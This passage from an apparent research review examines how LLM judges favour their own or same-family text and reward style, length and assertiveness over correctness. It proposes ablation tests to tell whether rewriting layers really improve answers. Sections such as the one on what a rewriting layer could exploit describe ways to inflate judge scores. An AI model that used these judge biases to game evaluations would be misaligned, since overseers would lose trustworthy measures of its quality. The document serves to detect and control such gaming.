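| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The gains range from 3.4 to 8.4 points and average 6.7. Awuni and colleagues note that this average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap is 1.09 points. They also say that the gains and gaps measure different things, so this compares only their size.

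Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each successive token. On average, tokens in same-family answers were about twice as probable as those in other answers. Including predictability in the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good writing might also be more predictable. But a rewriter from the judge's family would probably make answers more predictable to the judge, so it could well gain part of the advantage.

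These results don't necessarily contradict Żatuchin's. In Laurito and colleagues' experiments, each choice was between a person's text and a model's, and a strong shared preference could hide small differences between models. Answers to open questions also contain opinions and arguments, whereas the product descriptions all drew on one list of features. A judge may therefore favour its own answer for its content, and a layer that only rephrases text can't exploit that preference.

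### Wording or agreement

To separate style from content, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a third model rewrite both answers in a comparison into the same style. They measured self-preference with

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold panel's win rate for the same answers

The gold panel consisted of three models unrelated to the judges. It agreed with human annotators 74% of the time when checked on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting, so the researchers left it off the panel for this experiment. The scores are in percentage points.

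| Judge | New style of both answers | DBG before | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Self-preference fell by between 30% and 61%, so Chen and colleagues conclude that style contributes to it. However, a careless judge can also have a high DBG score. If a model's answers deserve to win 30% of the time and it picks winners at random, its score is +20 even though it has no self-preference. The rewriting may also have narrowed the quality gap between the two answers, which would move the deserved win rate closer to 50% and so lower a careless judge's score.

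In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested judges on reading-comprehension questions with known answers, focusing on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the rival's. Accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 points for four additional judges, including Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS 20B. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers, and the edits affected judges much less when neither answer was their own.

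Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This should reduce self-preference further if familiar wording drives it, but the judge chose its own wrong answer more often than before. They suggest that once both answers sounded alike, the judge picked the one whose conclusion it agreed with.

This experiment is the closest of these to a rewriting layer built on the judge's own model, and the rewritten answer did worse. That could also be because a clumsy paraphrase weakened the rival's argument. The setting is also unfavourable to a layer, since the judge had already given a different answer. But many AlpacaEval instructions have no single right answer for the judge to disagree with.

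Familiar text did better in another of Mahbub and Feng's tests, which swapped the explanations. The rival's correct choice came with reasoning written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice came with the rival's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, while the two weaker ones became less likely to. A layer that replaces an answer's reasoning with the judge's own may therefore gain more than one that only changes the wording.

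A hiring experiment comes closer to everyday rewriting, because job applicants use language models to polish résumés that employers then screen with language models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether the screening models favour text that resembles their own. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models preferred résumés they had generated to those written by people or other models, even when content quality was controlled for. The bias against human-written résumés was 68% to 88%, but that range also includes any general preference for model-written text.

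### How much self-preference is just bad judging

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges vote for their own worse answers out of self-preference or confusion. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when a rival's was better, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and measured again. A confused judge should vote for either losing answer equally often, so only the difference counts as self-preference.

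The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 evaluation pairs from repeats of four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng. The table gives some of the AlpacaEval results.

| Judge | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
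| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model was close to guessing and had no self-preference. Larger Qwen judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. Five of the eight judges tested on AlpacaEval had a significant excess. The 89.6% figure shows that earlier measurements were badly inflated, but the remaining bias could still move a leaderboard entry by several places. Its effect on an overall win rate would be smaller than the excess in the table, because the table covers only answers that deserved to lose. The AlpacaEval labels came from other models, so some of the "mistakes" may have been reasonable choices.

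Self-preference may be weaker still when the task has a clear standard. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) showed models corrections that a program had confirmed as valid. Models rejected 15.3% of corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of corrections to the same drafts. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. They also tested only mid-tier models.

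### Layers trained on the judge's writing

A layer can resemble the judge without being built on the same model. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours the output of a model that was trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model. According to Żatuchin, Dawei Li and colleagues found that judges favoured models related to them through training data or model family.

Aligner is an obvious candidate for this favouritism. It is a small model from a different family than the judge, but many of the corrections it was trained on came from GPT-4, which belongs to the judge's family. Ji and colleagues didn't train a version on human corrections alone and compare the scores, so their results don't show whether this affected the judge's ratings.

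Chen and colleagues found that shared training data can also reduce bias. When they fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, both became less biased towards their own answers, perhaps because their answers became more alike. A judge's preference for its own style puts a rival at less of a disadvantage if the rival writes in that style too, and this would help a layer trained on the judge's text.

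### What a rewriting layer could exploit

A rewriting layer can gain the most from tastes that judges share. These had the largest effect in these experiments, and a developer can exploit them without knowing which judge a leaderboard uses. A layer built on the judge's model family, or trained on its output, could also plausibly gain from family preference, probably by a few points. The case that using the judge's exact model would add to this is weaker, because much of a judge's preference for its own answers may come from agreeing with their content.

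Changing the judge can separate these effects, but testing one layer with two judges isn't enough, since one judge may reward any rewriting more than the other. A better design uses two rewriting models, each of which also serves as a judge. Suppose a GPT model and a Claude model each rewrite the same answers, with these invented gains in win rate:

| Rewriter | GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
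| GPT | +8 | +5 |
| Claude | +6 | +7 |

The GPT layer's gain falls by three points when Claude judges it, but only two of those points are self-preference according to Żatuchin's method, which subtracts the average of 5 and 6 from the average of 8 and 7. The third point arises because rewriting generally gains less when Claude is the judge.

The two-point advantage could be self-preference or family preference. Adding a second GPT model as a judge would help to distinguish them. If the GPT layer keeps its advantage with the new judge, the cause is probably family preference; if not, it is probably self-preference.

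The other 5.5 points remain when the judge changes, but they don't necessarily mean the text improved. All five models tested by Laurito and colleagues preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, while people mostly chose the other descriptions. Żatuchin also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that Gemini, GPT and Claude share 79% to 84% of their preferences for web page features. A panel of judges from those three families would therefore do little to remove a gain that comes from shared preferences.

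## Ablation tests that separate style from substance

Developers usually test a rewriting layer by comparing each rewritten answer with the original. If the judge prefers the rewrite, they credit the intended correction. But a language model told to fix one fact may also repair typos, smooth sentences and tidy the layout, and the judge reacts to all of these changes together. An ablation test isolates one part of a system to measure its contribution. For a rewriting layer, the fairest comparison is between two answers that have both been through the rewriter and differ only in the change of interest.

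### Rewriting the rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method for reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. They note that the method extends easily to judges that compare two answers.

One test of whether a reward model favours length uses GPT-4o to lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result. Both rewrites have GPT-4o's grammar and punctuation, so the test compares them with each other and leaves out the original. The difference between their reward scores is the estimated effect of length.

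Let W be the attribute, with 1 for long and 0 for short. R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that has attribute value w. For an answer that starts out short, the measured effect is

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

For an answer that starts out long, it is

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

The average of δ over all answers estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the reward would change on average if only W went from 0 to 1. The average over short answers can differ a lot from the average over long ones, and the short-answer average is the relevant one for a developer whose layer expands short answers.

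Reber and colleagues print eight randomly sampled answers, each with scores for the original, a version GPT-4o lengthened, and a version GPT-4o then shortened again. One is a casual forum post about the history of first-person shooters, with almost no capital letters. It scored 0.1167 as written, 0.1546 when lengthened and 0.1474 when shortened again. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that length added 0.038, whereas comparing the two rewrites suggests only 0.007. Averaged over all eight answers, the two estimates are 0.019 and 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length, but they show how much of the first estimate GPT-4o's tidying can account for.

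### The typo experiment and the two assumptions

Reber and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the true effect of starting with a vowel should be about zero.

GPT-4o's task was only to change how a review began, but it also fixed the typos. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after GPT-4o made it start with a consonant, and still −5.6 after GPT-4o restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore make the vowel appear to lower the score by two points. As the researchers misspelled more words, the single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, stayed close to zero.

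The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one. The second is that the reward is additive:

R(x, y) = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

Here Z covers features that rewriting never alters, such as the topic, and ξ covers those it may alter by accident, such as grammar. If both assumptions hold, R₂ has the same expected value in both rewrites, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves only the effect of W. Reber and colleagues prove that these assumptions are sufficient for an unbiased estimate, but they don't claim that every rewriter meets them.

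Chat answers could easily violate both assumptions. A model that lengthens an answer tends to add examples, while a model that shortens one may cut a necessary qualification, so the side effects differ by direction. Additivity fails if headings help a long answer but look out of place on a two-line one. It also fails when a judge's win probabilities are near 0 or 1, because an answer that already wins 95% of the time can't gain another ten percentage points. Converting the probabilities to log-odds helps with the last problem.

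The second rewrite also has to undo the first. In one sentiment example, a neutral question about folding clothes to be "perfectly square" became, after two rewrites, one about making them "frustratingly square". Reading a sample of the rewrites would catch failures like this.

### How much length bias remains

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models and compared the results with a naive measure, the average reward of long answers in a dataset minus the average reward of short ones. The naive measure gave much larger effects for length, and they concluded that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of measuring it this way. A reward model that NCSOFT had trained to be less biased towards length also showed a smaller improvement under their method than under the naive measure.

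These results mostly concern something different from the experiments in which judges rewarded length, though the two seem to conflict. Reber and colleagues tested reward models, not language models prompted to act as judges. The naive measure they criticise involves no rewriting, so their result doesn't directly challenge experiments that lengthen an answer and ask the judge again. Those experiments do have the single-rewrite flaw. The expanded answers in Soumik's test, for example, may have been more polished as well as longer. Polish can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges disagreed about whether the expanded versions were better.

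The most useful evidence comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used double rewriting on four reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the more structured version 89.5% of the time. A preference for length remains after the correction, but it is much weaker than the preference for lists.

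The 60.1% figure is also compatible with a small effect in Reber and colleagues' sense. It is the share of cases in which the verbose version scored higher, while RATE averages how much higher it scored. If most long answers gain a little reward and a few lose a lot, the share can be well above 50% while the average is near zero.

The content of the added words also matters. In a sample verbose rewrite from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains specific advice (jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day) and a claim about cortisol, new content that a judge could reasonably reward. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead added authoritative-sounding clauses with no new content to a fixed set of statements. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair of equal quality but marked answers down for obvious filler.

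Across 15 judges, Xu and colleagues found that cheap models strongly preferred elaboration and the best models preferred it only weakly. The coefficient was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, against 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus figure comes from a single set of 30 answers, so it is weak evidence that Opus has no such bias. These studies suggest that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, and that the remaining bias is mostly a preference for text that seems to add something.

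### Why more votes can't replace the experiment

A leaderboard with plenty of data might hope to avoid rewriting altogether and estimate the effect of style by regression. Xu and colleagues show when this is impossible. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer a to answer b are

θ_a − θ_b + c · (x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is its bias towards the answer in first position. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c. Every predicted verdict stays the same. An elaborate answer with quality 1.0 and a style bonus of 0.5 looks exactly like one with quality 1.5 and no bonus.

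Forty-eight sets of real verdicts contained no information about c, and collecting 26 times as many verdicts didn't help. Any estimate of c came from the statistical prior, which in effect assumed that quality and elaboration were unrelated. The researchers could estimate c from the verdicts when they compared a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, because the quality of the two versions cancelled out.

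AlpacaEval's length correction works slightly better because it estimates one overall advantage for each entry instead of a separate quality for each answer. It still wrongly attributes gains to length when a layer writes more because it has more to correct. A layer's developer can avoid this problem by producing several versions of each answer, which a leaderboard's operator usually can't do.

### A test plan for a wrapper

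To test a complete rewriting layer this way, the developer makes every version from the same upstream answers and has the same judge compare each one with the same baseline.

| Version | How to make it | Compare with | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | Leave the upstream answer alone | The baseline | The starting win rate |
| Placebo rewrite | Rephrase the answer, keep its length and layout, improve nothing | No layer | The rewriter's wording and incidental repairs |
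| Style-only rewrite | Change length, layout and tone, but no claims | Placebo | Deliberate changes of style |
| Content correction | Edit only wrong or missing statements | No layer | Better content in the original style |
| Full layer | Run the layer as users would get it | Style-only | What content changes add to a restyled answer |
| Stripped full layer | Remove the formatting and match the upstream length | Full layer | Gains that depend on formatting and length |
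| Equal compute | Spend the layer's extra computation on the upstream model | Full layer | Whether the layer is better than a second try |

The placebo applies the main lesson of RATE, which is that an improved answer should be compared with another answer from the same rewriter, so that both share the rewriter's habits. A placebo can also lower the win rate if clumsy paraphrasing damages good answers. In that case, the layer's corrections raise the win rate by more than the overall gain.

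*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a usable prompt for the style-only version. Under this prompt, GPT-4o polishes the text and may change word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, but not facts, numbers, arguments or conclusions. A developer would have to expand the prompt to allow headings, lists and changes in length. The study polished both answers in each pair, which suggests a further check in which the baseline's answers also get a placebo rewrite. If the placebo's advantage then disappears, it came from being rewritten at all.

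A rewriter may change an answer's content even when instructed to preserve it. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses GPT-4 rewrites that were meant to add rich formatting or references, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. If a rewrite meant to change only style also fixes an error, the ablation will count the correction as an effect of style. The developer should include questions with known answers and count how many answers changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, in each version.

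The content-corrected version is the hardest to make, because someone has to know what is wrong. The Mont Blanc answer needs only one digit changed, which a program could do. An omitted step in a repair guide needs new sentences, preferably written by a person who imitates the upstream model's style. If a language model rewrites the whole answer to insert the step, the fair comparison is with the placebo, not the untouched original.

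Stripping raises a similar problem. A program can delete markdown without changing the wording, but shortening an answer requires rewriting it. The shortened answer has then been rewritten twice, once by the layer and once to shorten it, so it should be compared with a full-layer answer that has had one placebo rewrite. This takes extra work, but it produces short answers that the layer would never write by itself.

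With the same compute as a post-processing layer, the upstream model could draft several answers and choose one, or criticise and revise its own answer. A trained layer may not do better than these alternatives, since GPT-4's self-critique beat Aligner on helpfulness in Ji and colleagues' tests.

The developer should then repeat the plan with a judge from another model family and with another rewriting model. Testing every pairing of judge and rewriting model, as in the test for self-preference, shows how much of the placebo gain depends on which model wrote the text being judged.

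### A worked case

Suppose an invented layer produces these win rates.

| Version | Win rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 50% | |
| Placebo rewrite | 54% | 4 points |
| Style-only rewrite | 57% | 3 points |
| Full layer | 58.5% | 1.5 points |

Almost half of the 8.5-point gain appears when the rewriter is told to improve nothing. Deliberate restyling adds another three points, and allowing the rewriter to change the content adds only 1.5 points, or 18% of the total. A developer who tested only the first and last versions would report the full 8.5 points as the gain from a layer that corrects answers.

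The four placebo points may still have some value, if the rewriter made awkward answers easier to read. Only human readers can settle that.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the remaining version, content correction in the original style, has a win rate of 53%. Correcting the content first adds three points, and everything else the layer does adds 5.5. In the table, the content came last and added only 1.5. The discrepancy is the interaction between the two kinds of change:

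58.5 − 57 − 53 + 50 = −1.5

A negative interaction means that the changes partly duplicate each other. If an answer narrowly loses to the baseline, a better layout or a corrected number might each be enough to make it win. Making both changes still produces only one win, so whichever comes first gets the credit. The interaction can also be positive, for example when numbered steps make it easier for the judge to notice that a missing step has been added.

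Both figures for content are correct, but they measure different things. The layer would lose 1.5 points if it could only restyle, and correction alone would gain three. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over the two orders, assigns 2.25 points to content and 6.25 to the rest. That is a reasonable summary if a developer needs a single number, but it hides the overlap, so publishing all the win rates is better.

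Chance matters more for these small steps than for the total. If the score difference between the style-only version and the full layer has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 95% interval for the 1.5-point content gain is roughly −0.6 to 3.6. The developer would need about 3,100 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. This evidence is too weak to show either that the layer improves content or that it adds only style.

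### Studies that ran some of these controls

Several studies of refinement, in which a model revises a first attempt, include parts of this plan. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tested agents that shop online or carry out simulated science tasks. It compared revising an attempt after reading a critique with making a fresh attempt on the same computing budget. Revising with a critique produced consistently larger gains, so the gains didn't come only from having another try. Because these tasks have measurable outcomes, the result is stronger evidence than a judge's preference would be.

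*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) removed the critique from a system that revises solutions to mathematics problems. For one seven-billion-parameter model, including the critique raised accuracy from 65.0% to 67.5% on one benchmark and from 44.9% to 47.2% on another. The study also counted corrections and new errors separately. Corrections continued over repeated revisions, while new errors stayed limited. A test of a layer for chat answers needs the same two counts, because the average can stay stable even when many answers improve and many others get worse.

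Of these studies, *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) has the closest thing to a placebo. A model refined abstracts until they had almost stopped changing, then received feedback that was targeted, generic or meant for something else.

| Feedback | Size of the change | Useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Mismatched | 0.43 | Near zero |
| Generic | 0.26 | Near zero |

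Irrelevant feedback changed the text nearly as much as relevant feedback did but brought almost no improvement. Extensive editing is therefore poor evidence that a layer has improved an answer.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in adequacy (how faithfully a translation conveys the original) were smaller and less consistent. The refined texts also moved towards what the refining model would have written itself, which is the effect a placebo rewrite is meant to measure. Chat answers are a different task, but these results suggest that a developer testing a post-processing layer can expect a sizeable placebo gain.

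The published tests of Aligner and Mixture-of-Agents, by contrast, don't separate the rewriting model's style from better content.

### Searching for features nobody listed

The test plan treats style as a single variable, while newer methods try to find which stylistic features affect the score. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises the formatting, verbosity or tone of a preferred answer, leaves the other answer unchanged, and records how far the reward model's margin moves and whether the preference flips. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases and refine the list.

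*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. An explanation might be that the higher-scoring answer "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". A rewriter tests the explanation by adding that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

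Testing in both directions gives some protection against the single-rewrite flaw. Suppose the feature is worth t and the rewriter's general polish adds e to any text. Adding the feature then raises the score by t + e, and removing it lowers the score by t − e. The average of the two is t, and both tests succeed only if t is larger than e. But the two tests start from different answers, and the worse answer probably has more to gain from polish. In that case the errors don't cancel, just as they didn't when only the reviews that began with a vowel had typos.

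Plausible explanations often fail this test. Those written by GPT-4o passed in both directions 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Training on the test results raised the pass rate to between 38% and 48%. A developer who reads a few winning answers and concludes that they won because of their headings could therefore easily be wrong.

Some of the features that passed are plainly stylistic. Two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 gave v = 24 and v = 4, both wrong, since v is −1. The reward model scored them 4.8 and 2.4, and removing the first answer's step-by-step working cut its score by 3.6. Other features mix style with content. To test whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that begin with a direct reply, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled answer that had referred to cattle as having "wings or the ability to fly". The score rose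 from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new opening also supplied the correct answer.

He and colleagues also used the method to find six habits that may earn undeserved reward from one model, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, and stating things more decisively. A developer could check a layer's output for each of them. When they fine-tuned reward models to resist these habits, they also trained a second model on the same amount of ordinary data, a control that many wrapper studies lack. On a test of resistance to such tricks, one reward model's score rose from 70.2% to 77.8% with the targeted data and to 74.8% with the ordinary data, so more than half of the improvement came from additional training of any kind.

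## Checks against human votes and known answers

An ablation test can separate style from substance, but a judge model still scores every version. If the judge misses factual errors, its scores will rise too little when a post-processing layer corrects them and fall too little when the layer adds new ones. Human readers and questions with known answers can show whether the answers themselves improved.

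### What a factual error cost in 2024

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) edited one model's answers to the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts and measured how much the model's score fell. They had GPT-4o-mini write three versions of every answer, one sarcastic, one as compressed as possible, and one bland and repetitive, and told it not to change or remove any factual claim. For a fourth version, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by replacing "always" with "never".

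| Edit to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Bland | 8% |
| One factual error | 13% |
| Concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

These are shares of the original score, so a model that started at 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors and to less than 2 with the sarcasm.

The 13% probably understates how heavily a good judge would penalize factual errors. To save money, the researchers replaced the benchmark's usual GPT-4 Turbo judge with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. The original answers came from a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama that averaged only 21.8% on their knowledge tests, so many were probably wrong before they were edited. The judge also compared each edited answer with one from an older GPT-4 rather than with the unedited original, so it could detect the new error and still pick the edited answer. The prompt for sarcasm specified an "obnoxious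 and irritating tone", which most readers would also mark down.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes judgment errors, such as missing a false statement, from judgment biases, such as favoring a style. A more knowledgeable judge should make fewer errors, but it may favor headings as much as its predecessor did.

Feuer and colleagues also had four LLM judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall score. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

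The correlations don't show that the judges decided on style alone. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT, and a much better model usually beats a weaker one on most criteria at once. The judge may also have given high style ratings to whichever answer it already favoured. "Style" had an unusual meaning here, since the prompt asked for varied vocabulary and a friendly tone and told the judge to mark down long lists. The editing experiment is better evidence because it changed one thing at a time.

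### Whether newer judges catch more errors

Judges have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Correct choices on JudgeBench |
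|---|---|
| PairRM | 54.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% |

GPT-4.1, the newer judge that AlpacaEval's software offers, still picks the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a judge on Artificial Analysis's panel, does so 7% of the time. On questions this hard, PairRM is barely better than chance at picking the correct draft. Accuracy on such questions therefore probably explains little of the gain made by the AlpacaEval entries that used PairRM to pick from sixteen drafts.

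The best judges are also hard to sway with elaborate writing. RM-Bench pairs a good answer with one that contains a subtle error, and varies how elaborately each is written. It is a fairly clean test of whether judges read for content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that a predictor using only surface features got 54.7% of RM-Bench pairs right, compared with 62.4% on RewardBench, a more widely used test. GPT-6 Astra chose the better answer 91.8% of the time when both had the same style, and 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The accuracy of JEV, a far cheaper typed decision model, fell from 85.4% to 76.6%.

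The results are much worse on ordinary prose. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether each of 200 general answers contained made-up claims, and gave them no reference to check against. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56.0% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and JEV 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The judges were very confident, and GPT-5.4 gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.96. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the researchers did not run GPT-6 on this test. But many AlpacaEval prompts call for this kind of prose, and the judge has no reference there either.

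Automatic judges also easily miss small changes in how strongly an answer states a claim. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence allowed, and had three people confirm the direction of each edit. They tested seven mostly small judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges changed their verdicts after only 5.5% of harmless edits to format, register or word order. But they detected just 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may", and 45% of those that strengthened a quantifier, for instance from "some" to "most".

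This affects how to interpret the experiments in which judges preferred more assertive answers. Deleting "may" changes what an answer claims, even if the rewriter's developer sees it as a change of tone. An overconfident answer could therefore gain from sounding decisive without being penalized for being less accurate.

A panel of judges helps less than you would expect from its size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, and that six such judges gave about as much information as 1.88 independent ones. Adding five open-weight judges raised this to the equivalent of 3.83, because the two groups tend to make different mistakes. If three frontier judges all prefer a rewritten answer, they may have overlooked the same error.

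### Why a high correlation doesn't validate a wrapper

Developers usually defend automatic leaderboards by pointing out how closely they match human votes. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' scores on two preference leaderboards and on two collections of questions with known answers, LiveBench and HELM.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
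| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two preference leaderboards agree with each other more than either agrees with the known answers, and the judge model agrees less with the known answers than the human voters do. With only eight models, these correlations are very uncertain. The standard 95% interval is about −0.3 to 0.9 for the 0.51 and about 0.2 to 0.96 for the 0.81. The table is consistent with preference and correctness being different, but it has too few models to establish how different they are.

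Even a correlation measured precisely on hundreds of models would be weak evidence about a wrapper, which can change an answer's layout without changing its accuracy. Ordinary models hardly ever differ in layout alone. Their accuracy, completeness and layout tend to improve together, so a judge that mostly rewards layout can still put them in roughly the right order.

AlpacaEval's raw win rate tracked Chatbot Arena closely even though asking a model for more detail could inflate it. One inflated entry also barely changes a rank correlation. If a board ranked 38 models exactly as human voters do, except that one was ten places too high, the correlation would still be 0.99.

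The same problem arises when researchers test the judges. On RM-Bench's chat questions, JEV was 10.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 when the better answer was more elaborate, but 9.1 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. Anyone who tested the two only on the first kind of pair would choose JEV, which is the wrong judge for a leaderboard that accepts rewritten answers.

The most useful evidence comes from comparing one system before and after a change. Feuer and colleagues tested each of three models before and after applying direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each model is named here after its earlier training data.

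| Model | Arena-Hard: before | After | Knowledge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 12.4 | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 40.8 | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 13.8 | 23.2% | 21.4% |

After training, all three models' judge scores rose, and two more than doubled, while their knowledge scores fell slightly. The training did improve Magpie's safety score by five points, but nobody could have predicted the loss of knowledge from the judge's scores. These results come from training, not post-processing, so a wrapper may behave differently. Its developer would have to run the same before-and-after test to find out.

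Two judges can also produce the same total from different verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, then repeated the run under other conditions. The last column includes changes between a win, a tie and a loss.

| Change to the judging | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
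| None (repeat run) | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 points | 26.9% |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 points | 38.3% |

Telling the judge to put accuracy before helpfulness had almost no effect on the score. That could mean either that GPT-4.1 can't detect many more errors when asked to, or that the two models make errors at similar rates. A stable score doesn't guarantee a stable rank. When Yorke placed the three unchanged runs among 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, so a four-place rise after adding a wrapper may not be due to the wrapper.

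### When revision makes answers more correct

Questions with known answers show directly whether a second pass helps. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, from the harm rate, the share of right answers that it spoils. If a is the accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · recovery rate − a · harm rate

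Suppose a layer corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. An upstream model that is right 40% of the time gains 16 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time loses 1.5. The better the upstream model, the smaller the share of right answers the layer can spoil without lowering accuracy. This may be why Aligner made Alpaca-7B more truthful and GPT-4 slightly less so.

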